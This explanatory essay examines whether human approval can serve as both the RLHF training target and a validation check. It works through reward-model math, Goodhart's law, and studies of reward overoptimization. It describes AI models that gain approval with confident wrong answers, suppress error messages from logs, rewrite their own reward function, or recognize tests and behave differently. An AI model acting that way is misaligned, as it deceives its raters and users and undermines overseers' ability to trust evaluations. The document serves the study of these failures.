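# Human Approval as Both Training Target and Validation Check in AI Systems

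## Validation in engineering and how human feedback trains a model

Large language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT, produce text in response to a prompt. Developers shape that text partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which involves showing people several responses, asking which they prefer, and training the model to produce responses of that kind. Developers also ask people what they think of the trained model, and take a favourable answer as a sign that the model is good. Human approval is therefore both the target of training and a check on its result, and it is not obvious that one judgment can serve as both. Engineers who build other products have long had terms for such checks.

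### Verification, validation and acceptance

Verification is checking that a product conforms to its written specification. Validation is checking that the product meets its stakeholders' needs in actual use. The current IEEE standard for systems, software and hardware makes the same distinction (IEEE, 2025). NASA's *Distinctions between Product Verification and Product Validation*, a section of the agency's systems engineering handbook, defines verification as proof that the product complies with every "shall" statement in the requirements, and validation as showing that it does its intended job in its intended environment. In 1984, Barry Boehm, a software engineer at the contractor TRW, reduced the difference to two questions, which GlobalSpec's *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems* repeats: "am I building the product right?" for verification and "am I building the right product?"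 for validation.

A product can pass one check and fail the other. Boehm (1979), in *Software Engineering*, described a project with exemplary programming that produced an order-processing system more error-prone and more frustrating to use than the manual one before it. In his view, an engineer who turns an arbitrary specification into a correct program has done only part of the job.

ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2023), the international standard on system life cycles, defines a stakeholder as anyone with a right, share, claim or interest in a system. This includes customers, users, regulators and people whom the system negatively affects. Their interests can conflict, so anyone planning a validation has to decide whose needs count and who will represent them. NASA's *Product Validation* recommends involving, whenever possible, the people who will operate or use the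 product. For example, if pilots must be able to read a set of controls in low light, a pilot can test the controls by performing flight tasks in a cockpit mock-up under that light.

An acceptance judgment is a stakeholder's verdict that a product, or one output of it, is good enough. (NASA's *Product Verification* uses "acceptance" more narrowly, for the checks on each flight unit that show its workmanship matches an already verified design.) Validation can also use other evidence. For example, an observer in the mock-up may see the pilot misread a dial even if the pilot reports no trouble. But for many products the usual evidence is the verdict of the people who will use them, and this is the kind that matters for language models.

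The verdict carries weight because of how the product was developed. Boehm's formal definition of 1984, reproduced in course slides from UC Irvine, places validation at the end of development. A team writes down requirements, builds to them, and then presents the product to people whose reactions did not steer every design step. Those people may be poor judges in some respects because they are impatient, like a polished surface, or don't know how the product works inside. But the designers did not build the product around those weaknesses, so a bad product is not especially likely to please them. It might please them by luck, but more often they reject it. In another of Boehm's cases, doctors found some medical information systems so unacceptable that the systems were scrapped.

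### The RLHF pipeline

RLHF starts from a model that has already learned to predict text. People write good responses to a set of prompts, and developers train the model to imitate these demonstrations. This produces a starting policy. In reinforcement learning, a policy is the model being trained, viewed as a rule that turns prompts into responses. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran the whole pipeline on two small open models. At this stage, they trained one to imitate answers and arguments about long passages, and the other to imitate reference solutions to programming problems.

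Developers then collect comparisons. Raters, people recruited to judge outputs, see a prompt with two responses and mark the one they prefer. Users sometimes do the same when an application shows them a pair. Lambert explains in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his online book on RLHF, that comparisons are appealing because people can tell a good answer from a bad one far more easily than they can write a good one. Some interfaces let raters record how strongly they prefer a response, for instance on an eight-point scale, but developers reduce this to a choice between the two responses before training on it. The choice shows only that the rater judged one response better than the other, and both may be wrong.

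Raters are too slow and too expensive to score every response that training will generate, so developers train a second model to predict their choices. This reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, r. Developers fit it by minimizing, across all the comparisons, the loss

−log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. The value of σ at the score gap is the predicted chance that a rater prefers the first response to the second. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 1.1 gives about 75%. With that gap, the loss is 0.29 if the rater did prefer the higher-scoring response and 1.39 if the rater preferred the other one. Fitting therefore moves scores in the direction of the raters' choices, and moves them most where the model had a pair the wrong way round.

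The formula uses only the differences between scores. Adding ten points to every score would change no prediction, so the score contains no threshold for "good enough", which an acceptance judgment does supply. Lambert and Calandra (2023) also report in *The Alignment Ceiling* that the best agreement between reward models and human choices, on comparisons outside the training data, is often no more than 60 to 75%. Some of the shortfall is presumably due to raters disagreeing with each other.

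In the last stage the policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring responses become more probable. Wen and colleagues used the most common one, proximal policy optimization (PPO). No human takes part in this loop. The score arrives once per response, after the final word, and the algorithm maximizes the average of

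r(x, y) − β log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

Here x is the prompt, y is the response, π(y | x) is the probability that the trained policy gives to that response, and π₀(y | x) is the probability that the starting policy gave to it. The logarithm, averaged over the trained policy's own responses, is the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's outputs have moved from those of the starting policy. The constant β sets the strength of the penalty for moving. If β is 0.1, for example, a response that has become ten times as probable loses 0.23 points of reward. The penalty keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model had data, to guard against overoptimization, in which the score keeps rising while real quality falls.

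The KL penalty restrains the policy less than one might expect. At the objective's exact optimum, the probability of each response is proportional to π₀(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β). With β = 0.1, a score gap of 1.1 multiplies the odds between two responses by e^11, or about 60,000. So at the optimum, a preference that only three in four raters would share becomes close to a certainty in what the model writes. Training runs move towards this optimum but generally stop short of it.

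Many developers repeat the loop because comparisons are most useful when they involve the current model's own outputs. Lambert mentions 14 stages of data collection for Meta's Llama 2. Another method, direct preference optimization, skips the separate reward model and trains the policy directly on the comparisons. Other AI models now make some of the comparisons instead of people, and in mathematics a program can often check the answer. Lambert writes that the balance of human and AI preferences used to train the latest models is unknown.

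### What developers want, what people approve and what training rewards

Wen and colleagues use separate symbols for three quantities that are easy to confuse. R* is the true objective, which is what the developers want, such as a correct answer. R-human is human approval, meaning what real raters or users say of an output under ordinary limits of time and knowledge. R-train is the training reward, the score that the algorithm optimizes, usually the reward model's output. Establishing R* typically takes several experts working without a time limit, which is too expensive on a large scale, so developers use R-human for evaluation and R-train for training. R-human reflects whatever weaknesses the raters have, and R-train does too because it is derived from their choices.

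An invented case, modelled on the question-answering task of Wen and colleagues, shows how the three can differ. The prompt contains a story of about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and the question of why the captain turned the ship back. A careful reading shows that he had seen a reef, but a hasty reader might conclude that he feared a mutiny. The rater has three minutes for the story, the question and the response.

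| Response | R* | R-human | R-train |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The reef", with one brief and hesitant reason | Correct | Rejects | 0.9 |
| "Fear of mutiny", with an assured argument and well-chosen quotations | Wrong | Approves | 2.0 |
| "Fear of mutiny", buried in repeated phrases and caveats | Wrong | Rejects | 2.6 |

The assured wrong answer scores 1.1 higher than the hesitant right one, so the reward model predicts that three raters in four would prefer the wrong answer. That prediction could well be accurate for raters who have three minutes and a long story to read. The reward model has learned the raters' preferences faithfully, and the problem is how much the raters could see in the time they had.

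The padded response has the highest training reward of the three, but any reader can tell that it is bad. Lambert and Calandra trace several familiar faults of chat models, including verbosity and needless refusals, to reward models that score phrases too highly when they don't help the user. If a developer trains on such a reward and then shows the result to people, they will complain, so this check will reveal the fault. It will miss the confident wrong answer because the raters prefer that answer.

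Wen and colleagues point out that misleading people is also harder than misleading a reward model. The policy receives only R-train during reinforcement learning, never R-human, so a trick that works on the reward model can distort human evaluation only if it also works on people. Only an experiment can show whether such tricks do carry over.

### The argument in premises

The case against using approval as both target and check can now be set out in order.

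1. An acceptance judgment validates a product only to the extent that the judgment did not shape the product. (A claim about evidence.)
2. RLHF optimizes the policy against a model of that judgment. (Empirical: it depends on how developers train the model in question.)
3. Raters make systematic errors, and optimization can find responses that benefit from them. (Empirical.)
4. Therefore approval after RLHF is weaker evidence that the model meets people's needs than the same approval would be for a product that nobody had optimized to win it.

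Wen and colleagues attribute the problem to Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to lose accuracy once it becomes a target.

A made-up example shows how approval can become weaker evidence that an answer is right. Suppose that half of a model's answers are right, and that raters approve 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. An approved answer is then right 82% of the time. If training leaves the share of right answers unchanged but makes wrong answers more persuasive, so that raters approve 60% of them, an approved answer is right only 60% of the time. Overall approval has risen from 55% to 75%, so a developer who tracked only approval would record a large improvement. Training could instead raise the share of right answers, in which case approval and quality would rise together. The argument is a reason to expect a given level of approval to be weaker evidence than it was before,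 but not to expect approval to become worthless.

Hiring new raters for the final evaluation, people whose choices never entered the training data, helps against a reward model that has merely memorized the habits of a few individuals. It helps much less against errors that most people share. The reward model has to predict choices on responses it has never seen, so it learns whatever raters have in common. If both groups read quickly and like confident prose, the new group will miss what the old group missed. An independent check requires raters whose mistakes are independent of the first group's, which is harder to achieve than hiring new people.

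The argument depends mostly on the premise about raters' errors. If raters never erred, R-human would coincide with R*, and training on approval would not make approval a worse check. Purely random errors would do little damage either, since they cancel out over many comparisons and leave the policy nothing to exploit. The argument needs errors that run in a consistent direction and that a change in the response can trigger. Some errors plausibly fit this description. For example, Lambert observes that a user can think a model less intelligent because it replies too fast, which has nothing to do with the quality of the reply. But this does not demonstrate an effect on a trained model, and the size of the effect may differ a good deal between tasks that a rater can check in a minute and tasks that would take an expert a day.

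The premise about RLHF is true by construction for the pipeline described above. It is less true of a model that learned mathematics from a program that checks answers, since that reward is close to R* and does not depend on anyone's approval. For a commercial model trained on a mixture of feedback, outsiders often cannot tell how far the premise holds.

### The objection from iterative development

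Engineers revise specifications and consult users throughout development. NASA advises validation "as early and as iteratively as possible", because late redesign costs more, and allows for it in every phase of development, using models or prototypes in place of the finished product. If a product fails validation, the team may redesign it and validate again. Boehm's *Seven Basic Principles of Software Engineering* includes continuous validation, whatever his formal definition implied about timing. His 1979 paper had already cited IBM's experience that requirements changed by 25% during development on an average project. These practices let people's reactions shape the product, and engineers still treat customer acceptance as evidence. The objection is that RLHF does the same thing with better tools, and that taking the premise about independence seriously would mean condemning most of modern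 engineering too.

Those who defend the argument reply that RLHF differs in how many adjustments it makes and in what each adjustment responds to. A project team might hold a few dozen reviews with its customers, while an RLHF run can score tens of thousands of responses and changes the policy a little after every batch. Ordinary products are also harder to change. Boehm described how developers who release a first version and then try to tune it to users' experience have much less room to adjust than they expected, because users' workarounds for the defects have become routine. A language model has no comparable constraint during training, when nearly anything about a response can change, including its tone, length, choice of evidence and whether it admits doubt.

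A customer's complaint also usually comes with a reason, and the engineer who receives it knows roughly what the product is for. If a customer says a program feels slow, the engineer can make it faster or make the progress bar move more smoothly, and knows which one the customer wants. A reward is only a number, and the algorithm raises the probability of whatever scored higher, whether the answer was better or only looked better. Engineers may not be watching for the difference either. Lambert and Calandra describe a common working assumption in reinforcement learning that the model is improving as long as the reward is increasing, and they warn that rewards and evaluations can quickly contaminate each other unless researchers isolate them.

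The reply describes the mechanism well, but everything in it is a matter of degree. The KL penalty limits how far the policy moves, a developer can stop a run early, and fourteen rounds of new comparisons give raters repeated chances to object to a trick that has begun to annoy them. Some ordinary software development also now resembles RLHF quite closely. Companies test variants on small groups of users and keep the ones that do well, and Lambert notes that AI applications collect preferences from users in much the same way, sometimes to train the next model and sometimes only to compare existing ones. A product tuned through thousands of such trials may have the same weakness as a model after RLHF, in which case the objection shows only that the problem is wider than AI.

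Developers therefore have to measure how much less reliable approval becomes as a check when it is also the training target. This requires an estimate of R* that does not come from the approval under test. By making the estimate before and after training, they can compare any rise in approval with the change in what they wanted. The cleanest source for the estimate is a held-out check, a test whose results nobody used to train the model or steer its development.

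## What theory says about one judgment serving as target and check

A held-out check can be independent of training in three ways. It can use prompts that played no part in training, judges whose choices did not train the reward model, or a criterion other than whether a reader approves of the response.

### New cases, new judges and a new criterion

In the earlier example about why the captain turned his ship back, raters with three minutes to read preferred a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one. A different story and question would be a new case, and another reader with the same three minutes would be a new judge. An answer key written by someone who had spent an afternoon with the story would be a new criterion, because "fear of mutiny" is wrong by the key however well it is argued. The criterion would also change if the original rater came back and judged the answers by the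 key, even though the judge would be the same person.

Machine-learning researchers routinely hold back some of their data so they can test a model on new cases. This guards against overfitting, in which a model learns chance features of its training examples and so does well on them but badly on anything else. New prompts expose overfitting because the model scores lower on them than on its training examples.

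Testing on new prompts doesn't expose errors in the score itself. Suppose a response's approval score is its true value plus the raters' error. Average approval on new prompts is then a fair estimate of the policy's approval on other prompts of the same kind, but it still includes the error. If the policy has learned an assured manner that raises approval on any story, the error will be as large on the new prompts as on the old ones, and approval will hardly drop. A developer who sees no drop can conclude that the policy has learned something general, but not whether it has learned careful reading or just the assured manner.

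| What changes | Fault that the change can expose | Fault that it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Answers memorized in training | A persuasive manner that works on any prompt |
| Judges | Quirks of the original raters | Errors that most raters share |
| Criterion | Errors in raters' approval | Errors that the new criterion shares with approval |

A new criterion can also make the same errors as the old one. If developers replace their raters with an AI judge trained on human preferences, the judge may well score the same confident prose highly. Developers therefore need to check whether the two criteria err on the same responses, which they can do only if they know the true value of at least some responses.

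### Goodhart's law and its variants

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". People now apply Goodhart's law to almost any measure that someone tries to maximize. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms under this name: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. Each involves a goal and a proxy, the measure that stands in for the goal. In RLHF the goal is R*, and the proxy is R-train during training and R-human at evaluation.

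The regressional variant needs nothing more than an inexact proxy. Selecting for a high proxy score selects for the goal and also for whatever error pushed the score up. Suppose that true values across possible responses follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero, and that the error follows an identical distribution, independently of the true value. If a response has a proxy score of 4, its true value and its error add up to 4. Nothing in the set-up distinguishes one from the other, so on average each accounts for half of the total, and the expected true value is 2. In general, the expected true value is the proxy score multiplied by

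Var(true value) / [Var(true value) + Var(error)]

If the error had three times the variance of the true value, a score of 4 would imply a true value of only 1.

This is a mild problem. A score of 8 implies a true value of 4, so the response with the highest score still has the highest expected value, and a developer who knows the two variances can correct the estimate by halving the score. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of agents that are part of the world they act on, considers this the easiest variant to beat for that reason. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* suggests dropping it from the list, since the statistical relationship between proxy and goal still holds among the high scorers. Manheim and Garrabrant, however, call it the most fundamental variant because no inexact measure can avoid it. For RLHF, it explains why highly approved responses tend to be less good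 than they look, but it gives no reason to expect training to damage the link between approval and quality.

The extremal variant does give a reason. Here the proxy tracks the goal well over the ordinary range, but selection pushes into a range where it does not. For instance, a wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than it was designed for, so anyone who relies on its highest readings will misjudge the damage. Something similar could happen with raters. When a starting policy cites one or two sources per answer, raters can look them up, and citations are decent evidence of care. But if training rewards citations until answers contain forty of them, no rater will look them all up, and the number of citations becomes much weaker evidence of care.

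In the causal variant, someone changes the proxy in a way that doesn't affect the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of a reward model that learned to treat length as a sign of quality, because informative answers tend to be both longer and better. Training on that model's score makes answers longer without making them more informative.

Manheim and Garrabrant describe students who take two tests whose results are correlated, partly because some students are better at taking tests in general. If a teacher drills the class in test-taking, scores on both tests may rise, but this source of the correlation disappears, and any remaining correlation depends on other factors. Anyone who used the second test to confirm gains on the first would be misled, because the drilling affected both. A second measure of a language model has the same weakness if fluent,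 confident writing raises both that measure and human approval.

The adversarial variant involves another agent with its own aims. In the standard example, which may be a legend, British authorities in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras, and some people bred cobras to collect it. People disagree about whether a language model can be an adversary in this sense, and the answer affects which checks will work.

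### How large the errors can be

The regressional arithmetic relied on very large errors being as rare as very large true values. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) examine what happens when very large errors are more common. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls off more slowly than any exponential curve. When two heavy-tailed quantities add up to a very large total, it is usually because one is extreme, not because both are fairly large. If the error has a sufficiently heavier tail than the true value, an extreme score is almost certainly due to error, and the response's expected true value is no higher than that of a response picked at random. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) derives a worse outcome for some distributions, with proxy and goal negatively correlated among the highest scorers.

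A KL penalty does not rule this out. Suppose one in 10,000 of the starting policy's responses contains a glitch that the reward model overvalues by 1,000 points. If training raises the glitch's frequency to one response in 100, the average score rises by about 10 points, even though the other 99 responses are no better than before. The KL divergence is only about 0.04, so at β = 0.1 the penalty is less than a hundredth of a point.

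Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error is light-tailed and independent of the true value, and true value has no upper limit, the best policy's true value grows without bound as developers relax the penalty. They also examined two open reward models. Scores for 16,000 responses written by a small chat model were roughly normally distributed, which suggests light tails. A search for strings of text with extremely high scores found only ones that the chat model would almost never write. Using the best of them 1% of the time would have gained 0.02 or 0.03 points at a KL divergence of about 13.

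The weak point is the assumption that error is independent of true value, which Kwa and colleagues think real reward models probably violate. For example, dropping a true caveat can make an answer more persuasive but less accurate, so that error rises as true value falls. Light-tailed error does not prevent this. Kwa and colleagues also measured the scores of reward models, not human verdicts. A verdict of "approve" or "reject" has no extreme values, so the greater danger with raters is a modest mistake that the policy can trigger repeatedly, rather than one enormous mistake.

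### Training on a test and rejecting by it

Developers can use a measure as a target during training, or they can hold it back until training ends and discard any model that fails. An example that alignment researchers debated in 2025 compares the two. In the example, a model is aligned if it does what its developers intend. The developers have a long list of training ideas, 10% of which produce an aligned model. They also have a test that 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned models pass. A small change to a misaligned model that fails the test would make it pass without making it aligned.

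Of every 100 models, the two strategies would let through the following.

| Strategy | Aligned models that pass | Misaligned models that pass | Share of passing models that are aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train without the test, then reject failures | 9 | 9 | 50% |
| Train on the test | 10 | 90 | About 10% |

Rejecting models that fail a test preserves the test's value because no model has adapted to it. Training on the test instead makes the small change that turns a failure into a pass. That change is easier than making a model aligned, so the share of aligned models stays about the same. Similarly, an employer who tests job applicants on a French sentence will mostly find French speakers if the sentence is a surprise, but will also get people who looked it up if it was printed in the advertisement.

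Under both strategies, every model that the developers release has passed the test, so an outsider who doesn't know how the model came to pass can learn little from the pass. In RLHF, developers have already used approval as the training target by the time they run a final user study, so the study resembles a second use of the printed sentence.

The benefit of rejecting models that fail a test depends on the test and on the base rate, the share of aligned models before testing. If only 1% of ideas work, and aligned models are just twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, passing changes the odds that a model is aligned from 1:99 to 2:99, a probability of about 2%. A second test can help a great deal if its mistakes are independent of the first test's. In the original example, such a test with the same pass rates would raise the probability from 50% to 90%. If the same misaligned models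 passed both tests, the probability would remain 50%.

The main reply is that training on a test can also raise the base rate. Bayes' rule gives the odds that a passing model is aligned:

odds after a pass = [P(pass | aligned) / P(pass | misaligned)] × odds before the test

Training on the test may shrink the ratio in brackets and increase the odds multiplied by that ratio. If the ratio falls to 1, the test is useless, and the probability that a passing model is aligned is the new base rate. Rejection gave 50%, so training on the test then does better than rejection only if it raises the base rate from 10% to above 50%. If aligned models remain three times as likely to pass as misaligned ones, a base rate above 25% is enough. A test that was poor to begin with has little value to lose, so in the case with the 1% base rate, training only has to raise the base rate above about 2%.

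Those who make this reply argue that training on the test early could produce the real quality rather than an imitation, because a model's dispositions may be easier to shape before it is capable enough to fake a result. Rejecting models is also very expensive. In the original example only 18% of models pass, so developers would have to train five or six on average to get one that does. But training on a bad test can make the test worse than useless. If it rewards models for confessing few mistakes, an honest model that reports its errors will do worse than a dishonest one that hides them, and rejecting failures then removes the honest models.

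A separate objection is that the attempts may not be independent. The ideas on the list come from the same research community, and the runs share data, methods and often code. Perhaps alignment is easy and most ideas work, or it is hard and almost none do. As an extreme case, suppose there is a 10% chance that every idea works and a 90% chance that none does. If the first model passes, the probability that it is aligned is 50%, as before. If the first fails and the second passes, the two results cancel out and the probability is 10%. After two failures and a pass, it is about 1%. Developers who keep going until something passes will always get a pass eventually, whether or not the ideas work, so their strategy yields an aligned model 10% of the time, which is no better than training on the test.

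Real attempts presumably fall somewhere between independence and this extreme. Developers should count the failures, because a pass on the first attempt is much better evidence than a pass on the tenth. After a failure, they also usually try something similar to what scored well rather than drawing again independently, which makes the test a little more of a target each time. The test still guides far fewer decisions than a reward used to adjust the model after every batch.

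### Raters who see only part of the work

Raters make some errors because they lack information, however careful they are. For example, when a model runs commands or browses the web for a user, nobody sees much of what it does. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyse RLHF with raters in that position in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. In their model, the rater sees an observation, such as a log file, forms a belief about what probably happened, and tends to prefer the behaviour with the higher expected value under that belief. RLHF then trains the policy to maximize how good its behaviour looks to the rater.

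Overestimation is the amount by which a behaviour looks better than it is, and underestimation the amount by which it looks worse. Averaged over everything a policy does,

apparent value = true value + overestimation − underestimation

Suppose that no policy has both the highest apparent value and the highest true value. The policy with the highest apparent value then has more apparent value and less true value than the truly best policy, so by the equation it must have more overestimation, less underestimation, or both. Lang and colleagues call it deceptive inflation when a policy has more overestimation and higher apparent value. They call it overjustification when a policy reduces underestimation but also lowers true value, for example by spending effort on proving that it did the work. They prove that at least one of the two must occur if the same behaviour always produces the same observation.

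In one of their examples, an agent installs software and a rater reads the log. The agent can let error messages appear or suppress them. The following numbers are invented for illustration. A successful installation is worth 10, a failure with a visible error message −5, and a failure with the message hidden −6, since the user is left with a broken installation and no warning. Half of all attempts fail. A log without any message about the package could mean a hidden failure or that the agent never tried, which is worth 0. A rater who thinks there is a 10% chance of a hidden failure values such a log at −0.6.

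| | Success | Failure | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors shown, true value | 10 | −5 | 2.5 |
| Errors shown, apparent value | 10 | −5 | 2.5 |
| Errors hidden, true value | 10 | −6 | 2.0 |
| Errors hidden, apparent value | 10 | −0.6 | 4.7 |

Showing the errors is the better behaviour, but hiding them earns more reward until the rater thinks a hidden failure is at least 83% likely. Lang and colleagues simulated an agent and a rater of this kind, and the agent stopped hiding errors exactly where their theory predicted.

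The rater's belief may have been reasonable at first, if the starting policy often skipped the installation and seldom hid an error. After training, every log without a message hides a failure, and a rater who hasn't noticed the change still values it at −0.6. A rater who knew exactly how the new policy behaved, and reasoned perfectly, would not make this mistake on average. But a rater can also be too suspicious of logs without messages. In another example, a successful installation leaves no message unless the agent turns on detailed logging, which produces a long log that the user would prefer not to see. With an overly suspicious rater, RLHF trains the agent to produce the long log anyway.

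More data does not necessarily solve the problem. When raters see everything and choose according to the formula used to fit reward models, unlimited comparisons determine the value of every behaviour up to a constant. Lang and colleagues prove that comparisons may not determine these values when raters see only part of what happens, even if the algorithm knows exactly what the raters believe. For example, a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so no set of comparisons based on the log can show whether raters would value the two cases differently. Adding more raters, or more expert ones, would not help if they also saw only the log. Someone would have to inspect the computer, which amounts to using a new criterion.

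The prospects are better in the logging example, where comparisons contain enough information in principle. In four small simulations, an algorithm that accounted for the raters' beliefs found the best policy three times, though Lang and colleagues attribute one of those successes to luck. Ordinary RLHF never found it. It is doubtful that anyone could specify real raters' beliefs well enough to do this outside a toy problem. The theorem also describes fully optimized policies, and actual training stops short of that, so the theorem establishes the direction of the pressure, but experiments are needed to measure its size in practice.

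### Whether the model has to want approval

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that reinforcement learning gives no general reason to expect a model that sets out to please its raters, though words such as "deceptive" suggest one. In his account, reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. If someone presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts rubbish in a bin, training reinforces the robot's habits of recognizing rubbish and picking it up. It does not reinforce thoughts about the button, because they played no part in those successes. Turner uses the term "reward optimizer" only for an agent that would reliably choose getting the reward without doing the task over doing the task without reward, and he does not expect training to produce one by default.

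Turner rejects the objection that training should produce models that seek reward because it selects for high reward. He argues that it selects just as strongly for everything that accompanies reward. If an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training favours seeking reward, seeking the goal and seeking red things equally. Evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, yet few people make that their aim. Turner limits the argument to a family of algorithms that includes PPO, the usual choice for RLHF.

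In *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, Turner withdraws his earlier claim that a system would know nothing about reward early in training, because language models have already read about it by then. He now thinks reward optimizers are more likely than he did in 2022, but still doesn't expect ordinary training to produce one spontaneously. He points to an experiment in which the AI company Anthropic tried to nudge its model Claude step by step towards rewriting its own reward function. Claude did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials. Critics respond that even a simple algorithm can train a policy that itself learns to track reward, and that some recent models seem to aim to complete the task as scored, at least when writing code.

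Even if Turner is right, the case against using approval as both target and check survives, because it never depended on what the model wants. Approval becomes weaker evidence whenever raters approve more of the wrong answers, whatever the cause. A policy might gain that extra approval because assured answers scored well in training and it acquired an assured style, or because it worked out what raters like and supplied it. If the approval rates are the same, approval is weakened equally as evidence in both cases. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* did not expect its 2022 models to be capable of adversarial strategies, so the overoptimization it studied did not require an intention to please. Turner also says that recent models sometimes find unintended ways to look as if they had met the specification, which is enough to make approval less reliable.

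His account does give a reason to doubt that the damage is inevitable. If reward builds habits, the outcome depends on which habits are rewarded. A rater who marks down every lie they discover might train a model to be honest, or to lie only where nobody will notice. The rater would rate both models equally well, so telling them apart requires a check that can detect the lies the rater missed.

The model's aims matter more for a check kept out of training than for approval itself. A policy that has only learned to write confidently will write the same way when its answers are graded against a key, and the grading will expose its mistakes. But a policy that aims to do well in evaluations might recognize the new test and behave differently during it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* warns that its results may break down once models can act strategically in this way. With such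 a model, even a check kept out of training might not be independent of the model's behavior.

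## Experiments on reward-model overoptimization

To measure how much less useful a score becomes under training, researchers have to judge a policy's responses at many points during a run, and repeat this for reward models of different sizes and for different amounts of data. Human raters would make this very expensive, so most experiments use another model instead.

### A reward model in place of people

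This research starts with *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI. They took a reward model with 6 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) from OpenAI's earlier InstructGPT project, called it the gold model, and treated its scores as the truth. A starting policy wrote pairs of responses to the same instruction, and the response that the gold model scored higher was marked as the better one. This produced 100,000 synthetic comparisons, of which they kept 10% for testing.

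Gao and colleagues then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict the gold model's choices. Each proxy supplied the training reward for a policy, usually one with 1.2 billion parameters. The gold model also scored the policy's responses during training, but its scores did not influence them. The proxy's score is therefore R-train. The gold model acts as the rater, so its score is R-human. That score is also R*, because the experiment defines it as the truth.

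The experiments optimized against the proxy using either reinforcement learning with PPO or best-of-n sampling. In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes n responses to a prompt and the proxy selects the one with the highest score, which leaves the policy itself unchanged. Under both methods, the gold score rose at first and later fell while the proxy score kept rising, so a developer who tracked only the proxy score would have missed the decline.

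### The two fitted laws

Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the starting policy. They shifted the scores so that the starting policy averaged zero. For best-of-n, the curve that fitted was

gold score = d(α − βd)

and for reinforcement learning it was

gold score = d(α − β log d)

Here α describes the gain from moving away from the starting policy, and β describes how quickly that gain wears off. Both depend on the proxy. Gao and colleagues found the formulas by trying different functional forms, not by deriving them from theory.

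For best-of-n, the KL divergence is exactly log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 1.4 for 10 candidates and 5.9 for 1,000. Suppose, with invented values, that α = 1 and β = 0.2. The gold score then peaks at 1.25 when d = α/2β = 2.5, which corresponds to about 1,400 candidates. With 10 candidates the score is 0.90. With 60,000, about forty times the number at the peak, it is 1.16, only 7% below the maximum. It returns to zero at d = 5, which would take about 200 billion candidates.

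Gao and colleagues settled on the form of the best-of-n law when they had data only up to n = 1,000, and the law then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

The reinforcement-learning curve bends more gradually. With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.4, it peaks at d = 4.5 with a gold score of about 1.8 and reaches zero at d = 12.2. The formula is probably wrong very close to the starting policy, where it implies an infinitely steep rise. Reinforcement learning also uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same effect, so the same divergence represents different amounts of optimization under the two methods. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak.

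Independent, normally distributed noise in the proxy would only have slowed the rise, so it cannot by itself explain the fall after the peak. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart, as the policy's responses become unlike those the proxy was trained on.

### Why selection alone can overoptimize

Best-of-n sampling overoptimizes the proxy even though the policy never changes, so no response has adapted to the proxy. The argument for rejecting models that fail a test relied on the same lack of adaptation, but best-of-n selection is more extreme. A moderate pass mark lets through many ordinary good cases, while the highest-scoring response in a very large sample is a single unusual case, and it may be unusual because the proxy scored it too high.

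Suppose that a proxy scores 999 responses in 1,000 perfectly, and that their scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The remaining response is assured nonsense with a true value of −2, which the proxy scores at 5. With a pass mark of 1, only about one passing response in 160 is nonsense, and the average true value of those that pass is 1.5. Choosing the maximum gives these results:

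| Candidates | Chance that the winner is nonsense | Average proxy score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 10 | 1% | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 10% | 2.7 | 2.1 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 4.4 | −0.1 |
| 10,000 | Over 99.9% | 5.0 | −2.0 |

Although the proxy is equally accurate in every row, it is a good guide for choosing among 10 responses and a very poor one for choosing among 10,000. So rejection keeps its advantage over training when the threshold is moderate and the number of attempts is modest. A developer who generates thousands of candidates and keeps the top scorer can lose that advantage without training on the test.

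### What changes the size of the effect

Larger proxy reward models did better. The best-of-n coefficients changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the parameter count. For reinforcement learning, one value of α fitted proxies of every size, while β fell as size increased. These patterns made it possible to predict the peak gold score from a proxy's size.

More comparisons also raised the gold score and reduced overoptimization, but the trend was less regular. Below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did barely better than guessing. Above that, all of them improved, and the larger ones generally improved faster.

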